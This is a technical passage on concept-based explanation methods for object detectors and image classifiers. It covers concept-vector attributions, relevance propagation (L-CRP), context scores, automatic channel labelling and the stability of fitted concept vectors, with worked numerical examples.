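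Mikriukov and colleagues computed 2,136 attributions in YOLOv5, for 712 boxes and the concepts "legs", "head" and "torso". With full vectors and the ordinary gradient, which is somewhat noisy, between 48% and 52% were positive in nine of the ten layers and 38% in the last. This resembles chance, but the way they fitted the vectors offers another explanation. The negatives for each body part were the other two parts. If each vector were a difference of means, the three would add up to zero before scaling:

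$$\Big(m_1 - \tfrac{m_2 + m_3}{2}\Big) + \Big(m_2 - \tfrac{m_1 + m_3}{2}\Big) + \Big(m_3 - \tfrac{m_1 + m_2}{2}\Big) = 0$$

Here $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the average activations for the three parts. The three attributions for a box could then never all be positive, even if every body part raised the person score. Mikriukov and colleagues used linear classifiers, so this may not hold exactly, but a similar constraint is likely. An attribution from such a vector shows whether legs matter more than heads and torsos. To find out whether legs raise the person score at all, an analyst needs negatives that are not body parts.

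The same change from image to box works for mined concepts. ICE, the factorisation method of Zhang and colleagues, estimates a concept's importance by taking a small step in both directions along its vector $p$ at each activation pixel and averaging the slopes:

$$I(p) = \frac{1}{nHW}\sum_{a} \frac{h_k(a + \epsilon p) - h_k(a - \epsilon p)}{2\epsilon}$$

The sum runs over all $HW$ positions in $n$ images. For a detector, Mikriukov and colleagues replace the class score $h_k$ with the score of one box and calculate the importance separately for each box.

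Importance in this sense is a slope, whereas a concept's contribution is its slope times the amount of the concept present. The earlier factorisation example had the concept vectors $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, with average amounts of 0.75 and 1 over the four positions. If a classifier averages the activations and applies the weights $(0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$, the slopes are 0.1 and −0.1. The contributions are 0.075 and −0.1, which add up exactly to the class score of −0.025. This exact split requires everything after the layer to be linear. In a detector, many nonlinear layers usually follow, so the slopes vary from box to box and the products need not add up to the score. A slope can also be large for a concept that is absent from the image, because it describes how the score would change if the concept were added.

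*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) traces scores back with relevance propagation instead of a plain gradient. The method can start from one detection, a selection of objects, or all positive class outputs before non-maximum suppression. The last option suits questions such as whether the detector uses wheels anywhere in the image.

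In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), a detector supplies the boxes, and a separate concept bottleneck model classifies two crops for each box, one of the object and one ten times as wide and high to include the surroundings. The method then computes how much each of 73 concepts contributed to the predicted class, such as "car". These contributions explain only the second model's prediction, and the detector may have found the car for other reasons. The method also can't explain why the detector missed an object, because there is no box to classify.

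### Explaining a missed pedestrian

A missed object has no box in the final output, but it often has one among the raw boxes. Mikriukov and colleagues ask the user to specify the box the detector should have produced. They then choose the raw box that has the highest IoU with the user's box and calculate the attribution of its score as for any other box.

Suppose a pedestrian occupies the box from (0, 0) to (100, 200), in pixels, with an area of 20,000. One raw box has the same size but lies 10 pixels further right, and another lies 40 pixels further right:

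$$\mathrm{IoU}_{10} = \frac{90 \times 200}{40{,}000 - 18{,}000} = 0.82, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{40} = \frac{60 \times 200}{40{,}000 - 12{,}000} = 0.43$$

The method chooses the first box. Its person score is 0.18, so a threshold of 0.3 removed it from the output, but the score and its gradient are still available. We can therefore study why the detector missed this person by finding what raises or lowers the score.

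The answer depends on which number the analyst calls the score. Some detectors in the YOLO series multiply a class score $p$ by an objectness score $o$. With $p = 0.9$ and $o = 0.2$, the product is 0.18. The detector is then fairly sure that any object there would be a person, but doubts that there is an object. By the product rule, the attribution of the final score is

$$v \cdot \nabla(o\,p) = p\,(v \cdot \nabla o) + o\,(v \cdot \nabla p)$$

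If "leg" has an attribution of 0.3 for objectness and 0.01 for the class score, its attribution for the product is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.272$. An analyst who looked only at the class score would conclude that legs hardly matter. Mikriukov and colleagues mention objectness as an alternative starting point but use only class scores in their experiments. For missed objects, it makes sense to calculate attributions for both objectness and the class score.

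A positive attribution for "leg" means that a stronger leg pattern would have raised the score. The detector may have missed the pedestrian because a parked car hides the legs or because the layer did not respond to them. But "leg" probably also has a positive attribution for many pedestrians that the detector finds, so to explain the miss, the analyst also needs to compare how strongly the concept is present in this box and in the boxes of detected pedestrians.

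Choosing by IoU alone can also be fragile. Neighbouring positions often produce nearly identical boxes, so a box with an IoU of 0.83 and a score of 0.02 would be chosen over one with an IoU of 0.82 and a score of 0.18. If the best few raw boxes give different signs, the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice.

### Misses that a low score does not explain

The method assumes that the detector produced a well-placed box but gave it too low a score. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this is true for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, a one-pass detector, on COCO's validation images. An object counted as missed if, at a score threshold of 0.3, no final box of the right class overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

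| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Well-placed box, but no class scored high enough | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Well-placed box, but only wrong classes scored high enough | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Correct box, deleted because of a rival box | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| No well-placed candidate region | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Well-placed candidate, moved off the object by the box adjustment | 2.5% | 0.1% |

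The method applies to the first two causes, which together account for 70% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 87% of RetinaNet's. When a wrong class wins, the analyst can also compute the gradient of that class's score to see which concepts raise it. Wrong classes were the main cause of misses on photographs of objects that a person rotated in front of a robot, so the share of misses they cause depends heavily on the images.

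When another box suppresses the correct one, the attribution should start from a different score. Suppose the raw box 10 pixels to the right had scored 0.5 and the one 40 pixels to the right 0.6. Both pass the threshold, but their IoU with each other is $14{,}000 / 26{,}000 = 0.54$, so non-maximum suppression keeps the second and deletes the first. The remaining box has an IoU of only 0.43 with the pedestrian, who counts as missed. The deleted box's score was already high enough, so it would be more useful to start the gradient from the difference between the two scores, which shows which concepts favour the badly placed box. Suppression itself has no useful gradient, because it either keeps a box or deletes it.

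If no raw box fits the object, the search still returns the one with the highest IoU, which may mostly cover something else. The analyst should therefore set a minimum IoU, such as 0.5, and report that no explanation is available below it. Mikriukov and colleagues note that raw boxes usually cover the whole image, but that assumption is safer for one-pass detectors. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, RetinaNet considers 163,206 candidate regions, while the first stage of Faster R-CNN passes on only 1,000. Faster R-CNN misses some objects because that stage gives a well-placed region too low an objectness score. Taking the gradient of that score could explain these misses, but it requires access to regions that the detector discards before the second stage.

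Box coordinates remain a gap because neither Mikriukov and colleagues nor Motzkus and colleagues attribute them to concepts. The gap matters less for missed objects. Miller and colleagues found that most of the many misses that look like placement errors in the final output come from the class scores. The gap matters more when the detector finds a pedestrian but draws a box that ends at the knees. The lower edge of the box is also a network output, so an analyst could compute the gradient from that edge. The attribution of "leg" would then be the number of pixels the edge moves per unit step along the concept vector.

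## Tracing concepts behind a detection with relevance propagation

L-CRP, a method from Dreyer and colleagues, traces a detection back to concepts without first fitting or mining a vector for each concept, such as "leg". It treats each channel of a layer as a concept, starts from the class score of one box and calculates how much each channel contributed to that score. A person then looks at example images to find out what the most important channels respond to.

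L-CRP adapts concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced for classifiers in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) groups CRP with Network Dissection because both use a network's existing channels, while Net2Vec and TCAV learn new directions.

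### Passing a score backwards in shares

Both methods build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides an output score among the numbers in the layer before it, then divides each of those parts among the numbers one layer further back, and so on down to the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is what number $i$ contributed to number $j$ (its activation times the connecting weight), and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ has received, then

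$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Suppose a class score of 3 is the sum of 2 from channel A and 1 from channel B, so A has a relevance of 2 and B has a relevance of 1. Two earlier numbers, P and Q, contributed 3 and 1 to channel A's value, so P receives three quarters of A's relevance (1.5) and Q one quarter (0.5). P and Q contributed equally to channel B, so each receives another 0.5. P ends up with 2 and Q with 1, which again add up to 3. In real networks the total is only roughly constant, because bias terms absorb some of the relevance.

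To see where one channel's relevance comes from, L-CRP sets the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero before continuing:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid c) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\mathbb{1}[\,j \text{ belongs to channel } c\,]\,R_j$$

If the analyst keeps only channel A, P receives 1.5 and Q receives 0.5. Continuing the propagation down to the pixels produces a heatmap for that channel alone, at much higher resolution than the channel's own grid.

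A detector also needs a starting condition, because its output is a whole table of boxes. For box $k$ and class $y$, Dreyer and colleagues set every entry of the table to zero except one:

$$R_{b,m} = \begin{cases} f_{k,y}(x) & \text{if } b = k \text{ and } m = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_{k,y}(x)$ is the box's score for that class. The relevance of the box coordinates starts at zero, so L-CRP explains the box's class score but not its location. Summing a channel's relevance over all positions gives its total relevance for the box.

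This total is closely related to the gradient. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf note in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that the basic share rule equals the gradient times the input in networks made only of linear layers, max-pooling and ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. Relevance therefore measures a contribution rather than a slope, and a channel with zero activation in an image receives no relevance.

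The basic rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If two numbers contribute 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 50 and −49. The epsilon rule adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which prevents division by zero but changes little here. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, and at its default setting the split becomes 4.6 and −3.6. The z⁺ rule drops negative contributions, so the first number receives 1 and the second 0. Each successive rule produces smoother heatmaps but follows the network's arithmetic less closely.

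### Finding out what a channel responds to

CRP illustrates a channel with the images in which the channel had the most relevance, cropped to the region its heatmap highlights. The older practice used the images in which the channel was most active. Achtibat and colleagues use four channels of a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys to show why this can mislead. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for laptop keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. All four channels were active in both pictures, so their activations alone would not have revealed the difference.

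For example, when YOLOv5 detected a sheep, the two most relevant channels in one layer responded to bright fur and to a face seen from the front with ears sticking out on both sides. No one had to label fur or ears beforehand.

As in Network Dissection, the disadvantage is that a channel may respond to more than one concept. Achtibat and colleagues studied a channel that helped to recognise watermarks in photographs of safes and whistles, as well as the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. These are all thin white lines, but some mixtures have no such common description. *PURE* (2024) describes a channel that responds to hairy dogs and to mazes, and splits it in two according to which earlier channels activate it. A channel can also combine parts of one object. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), the ten channels that carried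 the most evidence from an animal's head still drew about a quarter of their evidence from elsewhere.

A fitted vector avoids part of this problem because it can combine channels and has a name from the start, but it requires labelled examples. Motzkus and colleagues combine the two approaches by passing relevance back to one layer of SSD or Faster R-CNN, keeping only the part along a fitted concept vector, and passing that part on to the pixels. With a vector for "wheel", the heatmap of a detected vehicle shrinks to its wheels. The relevance no longer adds up to the class score, since the projection removes some of it.

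People can use channel-based explanations, at least in a simple case. Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image, and asked groups of 25 people whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, participants recognised the influence in 89% of cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 73% of cases where it did not. With Grad-CAM, the best of the four ordinary heatmap methods in the study, the figures were 75% and 53%. Participants nevertheless rated the CRP explanations the least clear.

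### Switching off the most relevant channels

To test whether relevance identifies the channels that matter, Dreyer and colleagues ranked a layer's channels by their relevance for one prediction. They set the channels to zero one by one, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They did this for 100 predictions and about 20 layers in each of four networks: two detectors (YOLOv5 and YOLOv6) and two networks that assign a class to every pixel (UNet and DeepLabV3+). The score measures the fall over the whole process, so it is higher if the influential channels come early in the ranking.

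| Channels ranked by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, epsilon rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Relevance, gamma rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| Relevance, z⁺ rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |

Ranking channels by activation did worst in all four networks. This makes sense for pictures with several objects, because the rider can strongly activate a channel when the box in question contains the horse.

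The advantage of relevance over the plain gradient is less consistent. It is clear in both detectors, but in DeepLabV3+ the gradient did better than any relevance rule. In the 2023 workshop version of the study, Dreyer and colleagues revised the figures slightly (in YOLOv5, 2.43 for the epsilon rule and 1.49 for activation) and added Grad-CAM, which scored highest on DeepLabV3+ with 3.79. The test gives good reason to rank channels by their effect on a particular output, but it does not settle whether to use relevance shares or gradients.

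It also doesn't show whether a person can take in the explanation. Under the epsilon rule, an average of 35% of the channels in a YOLOv5 layer were needed to account for 80% of the relevance, which would be about 180 channels in a layer with 512. An explanation that shows only the top two or three can be correct about those channels and still omit most of what produced the score.

### How much of the relevance lies outside the box

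The channel heatmaps make it possible to measure how far a detector relies on an object's surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues define the context score of channel $i$ for a class as the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box, averaged over $n$ detections of that class:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_{p \notin B_j} R^{+}_{i,p}(x_j)}{\sum_{p} R^{+}_{i,p}(x_j)}$$

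$B_j$ is the box in image $x_j$, and $R^{+}_{i,p}$ is the channel's positive relevance at pixel $p$. If a channel has a relevance of 6 inside the box and 4 outside, its score for that image is 0.4.

The score has to be computed separately for each class. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responded to a wavy texture, which is part of the object when it is a bird's feathers but part of the background when it is the water around a boat. Activations are a poor substitute for relevance here too. A channel for spotted skin was active on every giraffe in a picture, so using activations to score a box around one giraffe would have counted the others as context.

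To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues covered the backgrounds of 60 detections with grey, a random colour or two kinds of noise, at full and at half strength. They then measured how much each channel's relevance changed:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{|R_i(x_j) - R_i(\tilde{x}_j)|}{\max\{|R_i(x_j)|,\,|R_i(\tilde{x}_j)|\}}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is the altered image. If relevance falls from 10 to 6, the background sensitivity is 0.4. The correlation between context score and sensitivity was 0.80 for YOLOv5, 0.71 for YOLOv6, 0.68 for DeepLabV3+ and 0.55 for UNet.

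Context scores computed from activations correlated almost as well in YOLOv6 (0.66) and somewhat less well in YOLOv5 (0.71). Their main fault was that they were far too high, typically differing from the measured sensitivity by 0.40, compared with 0.17 for L-CRP. Activations may therefore be good enough to rank channels by how much they use context, but not to estimate that amount.

These correlations need careful interpretation because relevance appears on both sides of the comparison. They are good evidence that a channel's heatmap shows where its relevance comes from, but they do not show that the detection would fail without the background, since a channel's relevance can change a lot while the class score hardly changes. The context score may also understate the use of context, because a box contains some background. For example, a surfer standing on a board is partly inside the board's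 box, and the context score counts that part of the surfer as object.

Dreyer and colleagues computed the context scores with the z⁺ rule, which Sixt and colleagues criticise. The rule mixes relevance in non-negative proportions at each backward step, and Sixt and colleagues prove that repeated mixing gradually erases the differences between starting points. In a VGG-16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. Replacing the network's weights with random ones also barely changes the heatmaps of several such methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests this is because the heatmaps represent the input information that the network used, not how much each input mattered.

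The objection is probably less serious for context scores than for heatmaps in general. Convolutional layers mix information more slowly between distant positions than within one position, so information about where relevance came from should last through more layers than information about what was there. But two channels that respond to different things in the same place could well have similar heatmaps.

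### Frisbees, dogs and surfboards

Dreyer and colleagues noticed that YOLOv6's frisbee detections relied on channels for features of dogs. To test this, they replaced the dog in a photograph with plausible background, and the detector no longer found the frisbee. They also switched off three dog channels in a late backbone layer and ran the detector on unedited photographs. The frisbee logit fell by only about 6% in images with a dog and did not change significantly in images without one.

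The two interventions remove different things. Painting out the dog removes everything the network could compute from those pixels, in every channel of every layer. It also replaces them with invented pixels, which may alter the frisbee's outline if the dog is touching it. Switching off three channels leaves the other 509 in that layer unchanged, and some of those probably respond to dogs too. In a ResNet50, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) assigned the label "dog" to more than 146 of 2,048 channels. Information about the dog can also bypass the altered layer, because the neck receives features from earlier parts of the backbone. This could matter particularly for frisbees, since detectors tend to find small objects on the finer grids.

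The results are also on different scales. A 6% fall takes a logit of 2 to 1.88, which lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.87 and would rarely make the detector miss an object. The missed frisbee is a yes-or-no outcome in one photograph, chosen as an illustration. We don't know how far above the threshold its score was before the edit. The results therefore don't show that YOLOv6 usually needs a dog to find a frisbee, or that 6% is the full influence of dogs. Painting out an equally large patch of grass beside the frisbee would help separate the effect of the dog from the effect of the editing.

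In the surfboard experiment, switching off three "person" channels lowered the scores of surfboards more than switching off three "surfboard" channels lowered the scores of people. In some photographs, switching off three of 512 channels was enough to make YOLOv6 miss the board. A plausible explanation is that 97% of training images with a surfboard also show a person, while only 5% of those with a person show a surfboard. A detector can therefore gain much more from treating people as evidence for surfboards than from treating surfboards as evidence for people.

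Motzkus and colleagues found some positive relevance on surfboards, skis and a stop sign when they traced "person" detections through vectors for those concepts. They did not switch anything off, so their heatmaps show that these objects contributed to the score but not whether the detector would have missed the person without them. Achtibat and colleagues found that a classifier used a watermark to recognise a safe, but still recognised the safe after they switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark.

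### Prototypes for unusual detections

An engineer cannot tell from an explanation of one box whether the detector reached its answer in the usual way. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) address this in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, using drone images of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley. They studied PIDNet, which marks flooded areas, and YOLOv6s6, a larger relative of the YOLOv6 above, which they had trained to find cars and people.

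PIDNet needed an addition to the share rule because some of its layers multiply a signal by a gate between 0 and 1, and there is no obvious way to divide a product's relevance between its factors. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

Relevance propagation gave the relevance of each channel in one layer for every car detection in the training images. The detections were sorted by these values into four clusters, and the centre of each cluster is a prototype. The prototypes stood for white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars, with blurry cars making up 11% of the sample. A new detection counts as an outlier if its channel relevances differ markedly from those of the nearest prototype. In one case, YOLOv6s6 had mistaken a roof window for a white car. The method flagged the detection because a channel described as "white vehicle side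 windows" had much more relevance than in the prototype.

This would be a useful warning in an emergency, but it is a single example. Heydari and colleagues do not report how many false detections the method flags or how many correct ones it flags by mistake. The detector was also weak, with an F1 score of 0.57 for cars. Their test of switching off channels does support the ranking. As in the earlier study, ranking channels by epsilon-rule relevance or by gradients worked well, while ranking them by activation was only slightly better than a random order.

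The names of the channels are more doubtful. The car prototypes come from the stem, the first block of the backbone, where each filter covers only a few pixels. Such a filter can respond to a bright edge or a colour but not to a car window as such, which may be why the prototypes differ mainly in colour. This is easy to miss in the example images, because they are the ones in which the channel was most relevant to the "car" score. Even a simple edge filter will therefore be illustrated with parts of cars.

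### Naming channels automatically

Looking through example images for hundreds of channels is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) gave the CRP images for a VGG-16 classifier to the language model GPT-4o, which named each channel and explained its role in the prediction. In 78% of their ratings, 21 volunteers agreed that the name described a pattern common to the example images, but in only 61% did they agree that it fitted the highlighted part of the picture under study. Agreement that the name fitted the highlighted part was 85% for the most relevant channel and between 52% and 58% for the next four.

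These ratings measure whether an explanation sounds right, not whether it describes the network. In a picture of a cheeseburger, one relevant channel was named "wooden cylindrical objects", and its heatmap highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o generated the explanation that fries resemble sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. That may be true, but its instructions were to look for such associations, and it would probably have found one for many other channels too.

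Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address a more specific error. An automatic method will tend to label a spider-web channel "spider" if spiders appear in most of the images that activate it. To avoid this, the researchers pair each activating image with a similar one that barely activates the channel, and choose a label that fits the activating images but not the others. They tested the labels by generating new images from them and measuring how strongly the channels responded. Channels of a ResNet50 reached on average 34% of their maximum activation, compared with 28% for labels from SemanticLens, which uses only the activating images.

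The contrast can also remove too much. For a unit that responded to elephants, the similar images showed other animals in the same landscape. The method discounted everything the animals had in common and chose the label "elephant tree", a plant.

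## Checking that the vector comes out the same each time

A fitted concept vector can change from one fit to the next, unlike relevance propagation, which uses the network's existing channels and so gives the same result each time it is run on the same image. Suppose an engineer fits a vector for "leg" twice, with different negative examples each time, and a pedestrian's score rises along the first vector but falls along the second. The engineer then can't tell whether legs raise or lower the score, even if both concept models recognise legs well.

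### Why repeated fits differ

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, suggest three reasons why linear concept models are unstable. An SVM's boundary can depend on a few outliers. If there is a gap between the two groups of examples, many boundaries fit in it. The optimiser adds variation, for example through its random starting weights. TCAV also draws new random photographs for every run.

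The gap is a particular problem when a layer has far more activations than the analyst has images. A full vector in a detector can have more than 400,000 weights, and the analyst may have only a few hundred images. Schmalwasser and colleagues mention a recent image transformer whose last layer has 1,049,600 activations.

For example, suppose two channels always rise together, with activations $(1, 1)$ when the concept is present and $(0, 0)$ when it is absent. The directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ all classify every image correctly, although the first two are perpendicular. An SVM would give $(1, 1)$ for these exact numbers, but with noisy activations and few images, chance differences can shift weight between the channels with almost no loss of accuracy. The attribution can still change a great deal: if the class score equals the first channel, its attribution is 1 along $(1, 0)$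 and 0 along $(0, 1)$.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested how much the starting weights matter in a small network that predicts income from tabular data. Changing them had almost no effect on how much the vectors varied, so most of the variation came from resampling the negatives. This result may not hold for a detector layer with hundreds of thousands of activations, where an optimiser that stops early can produce many different vectors.

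### Combining separation and consistency

Mikriukov and colleagues measure stability by fitting the same concept $N$ times and multiplying two averages:

$$S = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{F1}(v_i)\right] \times \left[\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)\right]$$

The first average is the mean F1 score on held-out images, with all the other concepts in the study as negatives. The second is the mean cosine similarity between the vectors from each pair of runs. With 15 runs, there are 105 pairs.

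In SSD's sixth tested layer, the results for channel-only vectors (one weight per channel) and full vectors (one weight per activation) were:

$$S_{\text{channel-only}} = 0.962 \times 0.945 = 0.909, \qquad S_{\text{full}} = 0.891 \times 0.580 = 0.517$$

A cosine of 0.580 between two fits of the full vector corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees, compared with 19 degrees for the channel-only vectors. An analyst who fitted the full vector only once would have no reason to suspect a problem, because its F1 score of 0.891 looks good. If the gradient of a class score pointed in a random direction, two vectors 55 degrees apart would give attributions with opposite signs 30% of the time, compared with 11% for two vectors 19 degrees apart. Real gradients are not random, and the signs will agree more often if the gradient lies mostly along the part that all the fits share.

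It is better to report both the cosine and the F1 score than only their product, because they have different baselines. Two unrelated directions in a large layer have a cosine near 0, whereas a model that always answers "yes" can have an F1 score of 0.5. If that model's vector never changed, its stability would be 0.5, almost the same as that of SSD's full vectors, which do recognise body parts. Similarly, position-only vectors (one weight per position) in the last tested layer of ResNet50 had an average cosine of 0.976 but an F1 score of only 0.423.

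The cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept also needs a baseline. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) computes the average similarity between vectors for the same concept, fitted with different random images, and between vectors for different concepts. If two fits of "leg" were no more alike than a fit of "leg" and a fit of "head", a high cosine similarity would be little evidence that the vectors represent legs specifically.

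### Results for three detectors and three classifiers

Mikriukov and colleagues measured stability in ten layers each of the detectors YOLOv5s (the small YOLOv5), Faster R-CNN and SSD, and in seven layers each of the classifiers ResNet50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet-B0. They tested the detectors with the mined legs, heads and torsos pasted onto noise, and the classifiers with stripes, zigzags and dots from Broden. Each of the 15 runs used 80 images per concept for fitting and 20 to compute the F1 score.

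The table shows, for each detector, the layer where channel-only vectors were most stable.

| Detector | Layer | Channel-only: stability | Full: stability | Full: F1 | Full: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 6th | 0.915 | 0.538 | 0.872 | 0.617 |
| Faster R-CNN | 9th | 0.882 | 0.557 | 0.873 | 0.638 |
| SSD | 6th | 0.909 | 0.517 | 0.891 | 0.580 |

Choosing these layers favours the channel-only vectors, but the full vectors did not reach the same stability in any other layer. Their highest stability in any layer was 0.626 in YOLOv5s, 0.647 in Faster R-CNN and 0.712 in SSD. The gap was smaller in the classifiers, where the best channel-only values were between 0.876 and 0.900 and the best full-vector values were between 0.689 and 0.816.

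The number of weights probably explains much of the difference. SSD's activation maps shrink towards the end of the network, so a full vector covers fewer positions there. Over the ten layers, the cosine for full vectors rose from 0.244 to 0.844, while the cosine for channel-only vectors stayed between 0.916 and 0.972.

An analyst who needs a full vector can average several fits. Rabold and colleagues do this after scaling each vector to length 1, because longer vectors would otherwise count for more. If the errors of the fits are independent and $c$ is the average cosine between single fits, the expected cosine between two averages of $N$ fits is roughly

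$$\frac{Nc}{1 + (N-1)c}$$

For $c = 0.58$ and $N = 15$, this gives 0.95, so the average of 15 full vectors could in principle be as repeatable as a single channel-only vector. The gain will be smaller if the fits share images, because they will then share errors.

Shared images probably also inflated the study's stability values. Mikriukov and colleagues say the 15 runs had different initialisation conditions, but not whether they redrew the 80 fitting images each time. Even if they did, two random selections of 80 from the same 100 images share 64 on average. The collages also overlap, because each contains one to five patches from a stock of 100 per concept. If the patches were drawn at random from the whole stock, about nine in ten of those in the held-out images would also appear in the fitting images. The F1 scores would then partly measure recognition of patches already used in fitting.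 Neither problem affects the comparison between vector shapes much, because all the shapes used the same images.

### How many images to use

Mikriukov and colleagues also tried fitting each concept with 20, 40 and 60 images. Stability rose with the number of images, but 80 were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. They recommend at least 40 to 60 images in their results and at least 60 in their conclusion. Sixty is the safer choice, and Schmalwasser and colleagues used the same number of concept images in their experiments on classifiers. It may still be too few for street photographs, where legs vary much more in lighting, pose and visibility than in collages made from 100 patches.

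Wenkmann and Garreau studied the other set of images, the random photographs that serve as negatives. They kept the concept images fixed and asked how the vector's variance, summed over all its entries, depends on the number $N$ of random photographs. The answer is simplest for the difference of means. The average over the concept images is then a constant, so only the average over the random photographs varies:

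$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x} - \bar{z}) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar{z}) = \frac{V_z}{N}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{z}$ are the two averages, and $V_z$ is the total variance of the activations across random photographs. Doubling the number of photographs halves the vector's variance. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance for logistic regression and the SVM approaches the same $1/N$ rate for large $N$.

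How closely their experiments match the theory depends on the method used to fit the vector. They used between 10 and 300 random negative examples, fitted 50 vectors for each number and described the results with curves of the form $a/N + b$. Under a pure $1/N$ law, going from 60 to 300 negatives would reduce the variance by 80%. At one middle layer of ResNet50, the fitted curves imply reductions of 74% for the difference of means, 45% for logistic regression and only 7% for the SVM, which is TCAV's default. The SVM's small reduction may be due to its optimiser, which processes the examples in random order and so adds variation that more negatives do not remove. Either way, collecting more negatives seems a poor way to stabilise an SVM vector. Schmalwasser and colleagues, who refitted each concept with 30 different sets of negatives, also found the mean-based vector more stable than the SVM's.

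More negatives have a further limit, because the concept images are themselves a sample. If the analyst had collected a different set of $n$ concept images, the difference of means would have changed too, and its full variance is

$$\frac{V_x}{n} + \frac{V_z}{N}$$

where $V_x$ is the total variance across concept images. Suppose $V_x = V_z$ and $n = 50$, about the typical number in Broden. Going from 50 to 500 random photographs then reduces the variance by 45%, and no number of photographs can reduce it by more than 50%. Only more concept images can lower the rest. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the size of the concept set, larger sets did make the vectors more stable, for images as well as for text and tabular data.

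### Dividing a budget between runs

For a TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random photographs among several runs. In their experiments with logistic regression at the same ResNet50 layer, the fitted curve for the score's variance was $0.0396/N + 0.00134$, where $N is the number of random photographs. With 300 photographs, the second term accounts for 91% of the variance, so adding more to the same fit would reduce it very little. Averaging $s$ independent runs divides both terms by $s$.

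Dividing the photographs also makes each run's vector noisier, and Schnoor and colleagues show that this pulls the expected score towards 0.5. The table applies both results to a total of 300 photographs. The last column assumes normally distributed errors and an image whose attribution would be two standard errors above zero if one fit used all 300 photographs.

| Division of 300 photographs | Standard deviation of the TCAV score | Expected vote of the image |
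|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 300 | 0.038 | 0.98 |
| 5 runs of 60 | 0.020 | 0.81 |
| 30 runs of 10 | 0.013 | 0.64 |

The score is most repeatable with 30 small runs, but an image with a fairly clear positive attribution then adds little more to it than an ambiguous one. Five runs seem a reasonable compromise for comparing concepts. Someone who needs the vector itself, for example to correct a network, should use all the photographs in one fit, as Wenkmann and Garreau also advise.

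These numbers are only a guide for detectors. Wenkmann and Garreau did not test any, and they warn that the constants change with the layer, the network and the implementation. An analyst can estimate the constants for a new detector by fitting the concept ten or twenty times at two or three values of $N$.

### Smoothing the gradient

The gradient behind an attribution can also be unstable, changing considerably when the image changes too little for anyone to notice. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. They used 50 copies with 10% noise and compared the resulting attributions with those from the ordinary gradient.

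They recorded how often the two attributions had the same sign, and how far their sizes differed:

$$\mathrm{CAD} = \frac{\sum |\mathrm{attr} - \mathrm{attr}_{\text{smooth}}|}{\sum |\mathrm{attr}|}$$

CAD stands for concept attribution deviation. Suppose smoothing changes three attributions from 1.0, −0.5 and 0.1 to 0.8, −0.6 and −0.05, with only the smallest changing sign. The absolute differences add up to 0.45 and the original absolute values to 1.6, so the deviation is 0.45/1.6, or about 28%.

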